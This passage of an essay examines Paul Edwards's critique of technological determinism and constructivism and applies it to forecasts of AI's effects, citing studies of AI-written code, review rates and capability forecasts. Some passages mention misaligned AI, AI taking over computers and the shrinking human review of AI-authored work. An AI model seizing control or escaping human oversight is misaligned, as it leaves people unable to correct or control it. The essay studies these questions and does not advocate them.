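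Edwards sounds much more like a determinist when he writes about long periods. He writes that buildings, energy systems, debts and old institutions carry the past into the future and create "colossal path-dependent inertia", again citing the chapter among other works. Path dependence means earlier choices narrow later ones. He even says that human institutions appear to be in servitude to the "technosphere", the worldwide mass of human-made systems and the people in them, and that attempts to control it often fail.

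Yet Edwards ends by insisting that people made the technosphere and can redirect and repair it. His best evidence is the ozone layer. In 2015 NASA animated two versions of its history from 1974 to 2065, one with the 1987 Montreal Protocol's ban on ozone-depleting chemicals and one without. With the ban, the hole over Antarctica begins to shrink. Without it, ozone keeps declining, first at the poles and then over the whole planet. Edwards thought historians rarely wrote counterfactuals like this well, but this one works because scientists can model the atmosphere. The ban's success shows that governments can change the course of a worldwide industry. But replacing one group of chemicals was a much smaller task than replacing fossil fuels, and Edwards himself describes governments reversing their climate policies.

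### What constructivists leave out

The best-known alternative to determinism is social constructivism, a school of technology studies that explains the form and success of technologies by the choices and conflicts of social groups. Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* distinguishes a strong version from a mild one. Strong constructivists do not explain a machine's success by saying that it worked, because they think social groups decide whether a machine works, and that decision itself needs explaining. They also attribute no effects to the machine itself. Mild constructivists, among whom Brey counts MacKenzie and Wajcman, accept that technologies have properties and effects, but usually define these relative to a particular social setting.

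Edwards is much closer to the mild version of constructivism. When he says that an enemy could have jammed SAGE's radars, he is judging how well the system would have worked, whatever the Air Force or the public believed about it. A strong constructivist would have to leave that judgement out.

In 1991 the political theorist Langdon Winner attacked the school in an article called "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". He complained that constructivists studied how technologies came about but neglected how they affected people afterwards. He argued that they considered the groups that helped shape a design but overlooked those who suffered from it or had no say in it. He also said they ignored the deeper cultural origins of technical choices and any dynamics of the technology itself, and refused to take a moral or political position.

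Brey reviewed these charges six years later and found that they had been mostly accurate when Winner made them. But he thought most of them concerned the narrowness of the constructivists' subject rather than a flaw in their method. A scholar can find out why one design beat another without studying the winning design's later consequences. Brey added that more constructivists had since begun to study consequences, though these were still not their main concern.

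This defence works better for a specialist in design than for Edwards. He wanted historians to explain what computers do in the world, and in *Making History* he called evaluation the "ultimate responsibility" of historical writing. He agrees with Winner on both points, so a social-process account that stopped when the machine went on sale would fail by his standards too.

One of Winner's charges was that the actions of particular groups cannot fully explain technical change. Brey treated this as a challenge to the constructivist method itself, and in his 2003 chapter he largely accepts it. Constructivists had explained the success of the Penny Farthing, the high-wheeled bicycle, by the meanings that different groups gave it. Brey replies that understanding why certain men in late nineteenth-century England were attracted to it probably requires knowing something about masculine culture at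 the time.

Hans Klein and Daniel Kleinman raised a related objection in a 2002 article, *The Social Construction of Technology*. They argued that constructivists focus on what groups choose and say too little about social structure, the lasting arrangements of money, authority and rules that give some groups more power to choose than others. A constructivist can reply that every study has to take something for granted. Wiebe Bijker, for example, defended treating General Electric as a given in his history of fluorescent lighting, because he was explaining the lamps, not the company. Brey responds that if a historian may take General Electric as given, there is no reason to exclude larger structures such as an economy organised around mass production.

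Edwards is less exposed to this objection, because military funding is central to his history of computing and infrastructure is itself a structure. He prefers the view, taken partly from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, that structures and people's actions produce each other. That view could still lead a historian to understate how unequal the two sides are. Feenberg, in *Modernity Theory and Technology Studies*, thinks technology studies in general make this mistake. By stressing how many people shape a technology, scholars play down the control that corporations exercise from above, for example when they break up skilled work so that managers can direct it more closely. Similarly, a clerk may help shape an office computer system, but only the board of directors can decide to buy it.

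In 1980 Winner had also made a stronger claim about technology's effects, arguing that a nuclear power plant needs centralised, hierarchical management to operate safely and that solar power does not. Brey says most scholars in the field would attribute such effects to technologies in use in a particular setting, and would deny that the technology has any inherent power to produce them. That explanation fits another of Brey's examples, the heavy weights that European hotels attach to their keys so that guests will leave them at the desk, since the weights would achieve little in a hotel without a desk. It fits the reactor less well because, although politics may explain why a country builds one, anyone who runs it, under any government, has to deal with the same dangerous material.

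### How different could things have been?

Edwards had his own complaint about constructivism. He told Monea that in the early 1990s some scholars took a "triumphalist attitude" to the idea of social construction. They felt that showing people had constructed something debunked it, and some readers concluded that scientists had simply made it up. He thought some of what these scholars said was politically irresponsible, though he does not name them. His own subject gave him a reason to worry, because climate scientists build their data with a great deal of social effort, as *A Vast Machine* describes, and he did not think this made the warming any less real.

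Some people also took constructivists to mean that science could have developed different concepts and conclusions. Edwards thought this was sometimes true, "but much more often it's not". He gave no examples, so this is a historian's judgement rather than a finding. It also concerns science more than technology. Nature limits what scientists can go on believing about the atmosphere more tightly than it limits what engineers can build. For air defence, for example, the Air Force could choose between an analog and a digital system.

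The remark sets a limit on the social-process account. If no important technology could have turned out differently, the people in Edwards's histories would only be carrying out what the technology had already determined. But his account doesn't require them to have had unlimited freedom. Even if someone was bound to build large digital networks, whether the first ones serve banks or military bombers matters a good deal to the people living at the time.

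Edwards's 2001 essay predicts "major social impacts" from digital convergence, although he had criticised the language of impacts a few years before. The prediction doesn't contradict that criticism, because he had objected to a kind of explanation, not to any mention of effects. His next sentence asks historians to find out how things turned out this way, so he treats convergence as something that people had brought about and that would in turn affect other people.

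The sentence is still weak as a prediction. Edwards infers large effects from a technical trend without saying what they are, and Kling's questions about the Web would apply equally well to his prediction.

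## What does the critique imply for forecasts of AI's effects?

Edwards has made few forecasts about AI, and he once gave a good reason for distrusting them. In the 2016 interview, Edwards told Monea that nobody could write very good history of anything less than 20 years old, because for recent events "you just don't know what's important". By this rule, historians won't be able to assess ChatGPT well until about 2042, since OpenAI released it in November 2022. Forecasters have a harder job, because they must pick out what will matter before it happens.

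Edwards's example was Facebook. Colleagues and students treated it as permanent, but he thought it "could easily fade away and die in another 5 or 10 years". Ten years have since passed, and Facebook has grown from fewer than 2 billion monthly users when he spoke to about 3 billion at the end of 2023, according to its owner, Meta. Edwards was describing a possibility, so this is not strictly a failed prediction. But his own theory gave reason to expect Facebook to last, since a network that so many people and advertisers rely on has the technological momentum he had just been discussing.

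### Edwards on AI and extinction

In the summer of 2017 Stephen Luby, a Stanford epidemiologist, asked Edwards to help him teach a course on human extinction. They first taught it in spring 2019, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020). It covered environmental collapse, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend). The course led to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which supports student research on such threats. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, gave Luby and Edwards more than $1.5 million to launch the initiative.

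The course description fits Edwards's approach to history. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative attributes the threat of extinction to "social, economic, technological and political forces" and asks students to consider the role of human agency. Edwards's own chapter in the initiative's 2023 conference proceedings is about climate change, not AI.

Edwards gave his views on AI in an article that the Anchorage Daily News carried in 2023. He had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, which he called "ultraserious", but some were more afraid that an AI as intelligent as people would destroy humanity. He ruled out AI taking over all the computers it would need to do that, because there were "too many humans in the loop", and he expected them to stay there for another two or three decades. He considered climate change a bigger threat. He also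 disliked that people in the AI safety movement reviewed one another's work in online forums, which cut out academic experts. But ChatGPT and the rapid release of new models had convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety.

The remark about humans in the loop turns a social-process argument into a forecast. Machines depend on the people who run them, so a machine could not easily seize control without those people. But on Edwards's account, institutions decide how many people to keep in the loop, and they can change that number. He gave no reason in the article why they would keep people there for decades.

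His other statements give reasons why they might not. *We Have Been Assimilated* (Edwards, 2018) describes a world of "hybrid agency" in which people have let expanding algorithmic systems absorb them "all too willingly", and compares this to assimilation by the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs other species. The abstract for his May 2026 talk in Turin on military AI (Politecnico di Torino, 2026) refers to the increasing speed of weapons and to "ever-shrinking decision times", and lists human judgment among the major issues. An officer with a few seconds to decide is still in the loop, but may be able to do little except approve what the system recommends.

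### How much do people still check?

Software companies provide some of the best measurements of delegation to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before accepting. The share that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%, and automated review came to cover more pull requests than human review. Human reviewers each handled about twice as many pull requests as before and increasingly approved them without comment.

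Developers reversed accepted changes no more often than before, and the number of later fixes stayed about the same. This is some evidence that the company could safely check less, although software faults can take more than a few months to appear.

Delegation looks less advanced in the open-source projects that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers. By the end of the study, 17% of pull requests across 224 organisations working on AI had traces of AI. The true share is probably higher, since AI can write code without leaving a trace. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The typical rate for those with a trace was about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap. Among "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in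 early 2024 to below 30%.

None of this tests Edwards's claim directly. He was talking about the computers an AI would need to end humanity, and a company that automates changes to its customer-support software has not given AI control of a power grid. People at these companies also still pay for the tools and can withdraw them. But his forecast depended on people staying involved for 20 or 30 years, and at one company AI went from writing very little of the code to writing most of it in about a year. Three years after he spoke, he looks overconfident about how long people will stay involved, even if he was right about the takeover.

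### Can a program be a social actor?

Agents that write and review code also make it harder to separate a machine from the society that shapes it. Edwards had already seen this difficulty in *Hyper Text and Hypertension* (1994), which discusses a dispute that Peter Slezak started in the journal *Social Studies of Science* in 1989. Slezak argued that a program called BACON had derived scientific theories from raw data. Because he took computers to be free of social influences, he concluded that individual reasoning could account for much of scientific discovery, and that sociologists were wrong to explain scientific knowledge socially. Some of his critics replied that people had filtered the data before giving it to the program.

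Edwards agreed that BACON was a poor example, but he thought most of the critics had avoided the important question of whether a program could perform as a social actor. If scientific knowledge is whatever a community of scientists agrees to accept, the community can accept contributions from a machine. Scientists would only have to give the program's writing the kind of authority they give to one another's, whether or not it reasoned as they do. Edwards presented this as a consequence of constructivist theory, and he ended the article without deciding whether the theory was correct.

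By this test, the company that He and colleagues studied has partly made AI a participant. Its developers accept changes that AI has written, and software does much of the reviewing. AI can be a participant without having intentions, and it did not come from outside society, since the company chose to use it and sets the terms. But a historian who counted only people among those who build and maintain the company's software would now miss most of the work of building it.

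Edwards also complained in the article that constructivists relied on abilities they never explained. A scientist who pursues power by making alliances, for example, must be able to recognise which alliances will help. Similarly, how much work a company can delegate to an AI agent depends partly on what the agent can do. A forecast based on social processes therefore needs to include capabilities.

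### From writing code to shipping it

A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do, while an effects forecast predicts what will happen to work, politics or safety as a result. Someone using an impact model infers the effects directly from the capabilities, and recent research on programmers shows how wrong that inference can be.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools, ranging from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, with similarly active developers from a year earlier. With all of these tools in use, developers made 180% more commits (recorded sets of changes to a program), worked on 50% more projects, and published only 30% more releases (packaged versions of a program).

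Suppose a developer used to make 100 commits and 10 releases a year. An impact model would predict that releases rise by the same 180% as commits, to 28. The study's estimates imply 280 commits but only 13 releases, an increase of 3 instead of 18.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. People still have to review changes and get a product ready to launch, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. The authors estimate the elasticity of substitution between the AI's output and human effort at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. Their model has several stages, but a version with one stage and equal weights shows how the bottleneck works:

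Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here Y is finished output, C is code and H is human effort, and all three start at 1. The exponent of −3 is 1 − 1/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If C rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises only to about 1.24, and even unlimited code would not raise it above 1.26. If the company also doubles the effective amount of reviewing and other later work, perhaps by automating some of it, Y reaches about 2.27. The equal weights are a simplifying assumption, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real company.

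The impact model tracks C, while a social-process account also includes the decisions that determine H. The company with the 802 developers made some of these decisions. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The announcement itself changed little. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising as they gained experience, but the company did not come close to its target until the tenth month. By then it had moved much of the reviewing from people to software.

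The gain was also concentrated in newer codebases and barely appeared in the oldest ones, although the company didn't limit anyone's use of the tools. Lotus Notes had similarly uneven results at Price Waterhouse, where they varied with how the firm paid and promoted people.

The doubling is compatible with the 30% rise in releases, because a pull request is an intermediate stage. Demirer and colleagues found that pull requests on GitHub rose by about 150%. Neither figure measures the effect of AI on "productivity" in general.

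These results fit the impact model better than the gap between 180% and 30% suggests. The effect on releases grew as the tools improved, from 10% with autocomplete to 30% with all the tools together, and the effects on GitHub followed the timing of major model launches. He and colleagues found no clearly larger gain among AI users after any of three such launches, but their data did not show which model a developer was using. If later models can also do the reviewing and launching, the delay may be temporary, much as the productivity paradox eased after 1995.

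Releases are also a rough measure, since each may contain more than it used to, and the data miss much of the software that companies write for their own use. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at four app marketplaces too. The number of new apps rose overall, but their total use in the first three months after release did not. The researchers could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or people needed more time to find them.

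### Which forecasts does the critique touch?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made an argument close to Edwards's in *Democratising Risk* (2021), a critique of research on existential risk. They objected that much of the field treats dangerous technologies as bound to arrive. They criticized, for example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible unless technological development effectively stops. Researchers who accept this tend to study how to make a technology safe and give less thought to not building it. MacKenzie and Wajcman had the same worry about technology in general.

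The objection works against forecasts based on the idea that a technology's arrival is a law of nature, but less well against forecasts based on companies and governments racing to build it, since that is already a social explanation.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject determinism. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organisations must find uses for it and then reorganise around them. Electricity changed far more than office work, so the podcast host Chris Freeland undersold both AI and the essay when he compared everyday AI to "a word processor on steroids" in an Internet Archive episode with Kapoor.

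Narayanan and Kapoor share Edwards's interest in what happens between invention and use, but their estimate that AI's effects will take decades is also a forecast. They assume that organisations will adapt to AI about as slowly as they adapted to earlier technologies. Edwards's critique applies to this assumption as much as to a forecast of sudden change, and in both cases the forecaster needs evidence about how organisations are behaving.

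In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with members of the AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it reached strong general intelligence, roughly the ability to match people at almost everything, but would not be normal if it got there soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about AI's capabilities, a question Edwards's critique cannot settle.

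The AI Futures Project has since shortened its forecast. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. These are forecasts of capabilities, and the exception for a deliberate slowdown allows for human choice, so it would be unfair to call them determinist. A historian following Edwards would still ask who could bring about a slowdown, and what would sustain the funding without one.

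The critique applies more strongly to the group's main evidence, an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The speedup is an effect of AI that in turn produces more capable AI, so the two kinds of forecast depend on each other. A laboratory may have its own bottlenecks that faster coding would not remove, such as computing time for experiments or the judgement to choose among them. But a laboratory that expects to gain from automating its research has a strong reason to look for ways around them.

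Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) is more uncomfortable for people who share Edwards's outlook. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. The public and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. The critique of impact models gives no reason to expect either score, and anyone who used it to doubt rapid progress in capabilities was misusing it.

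Some of Todd's evidence concerns effects. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Haigh argued that precedent often suggests slower change than enthusiasts promise, but a forecaster who relied on precedent here would have done worse than one who believed the companies. However, revenue measures what customers pay rather than what they gain. Attewell made the same objection about spending on mainframes.
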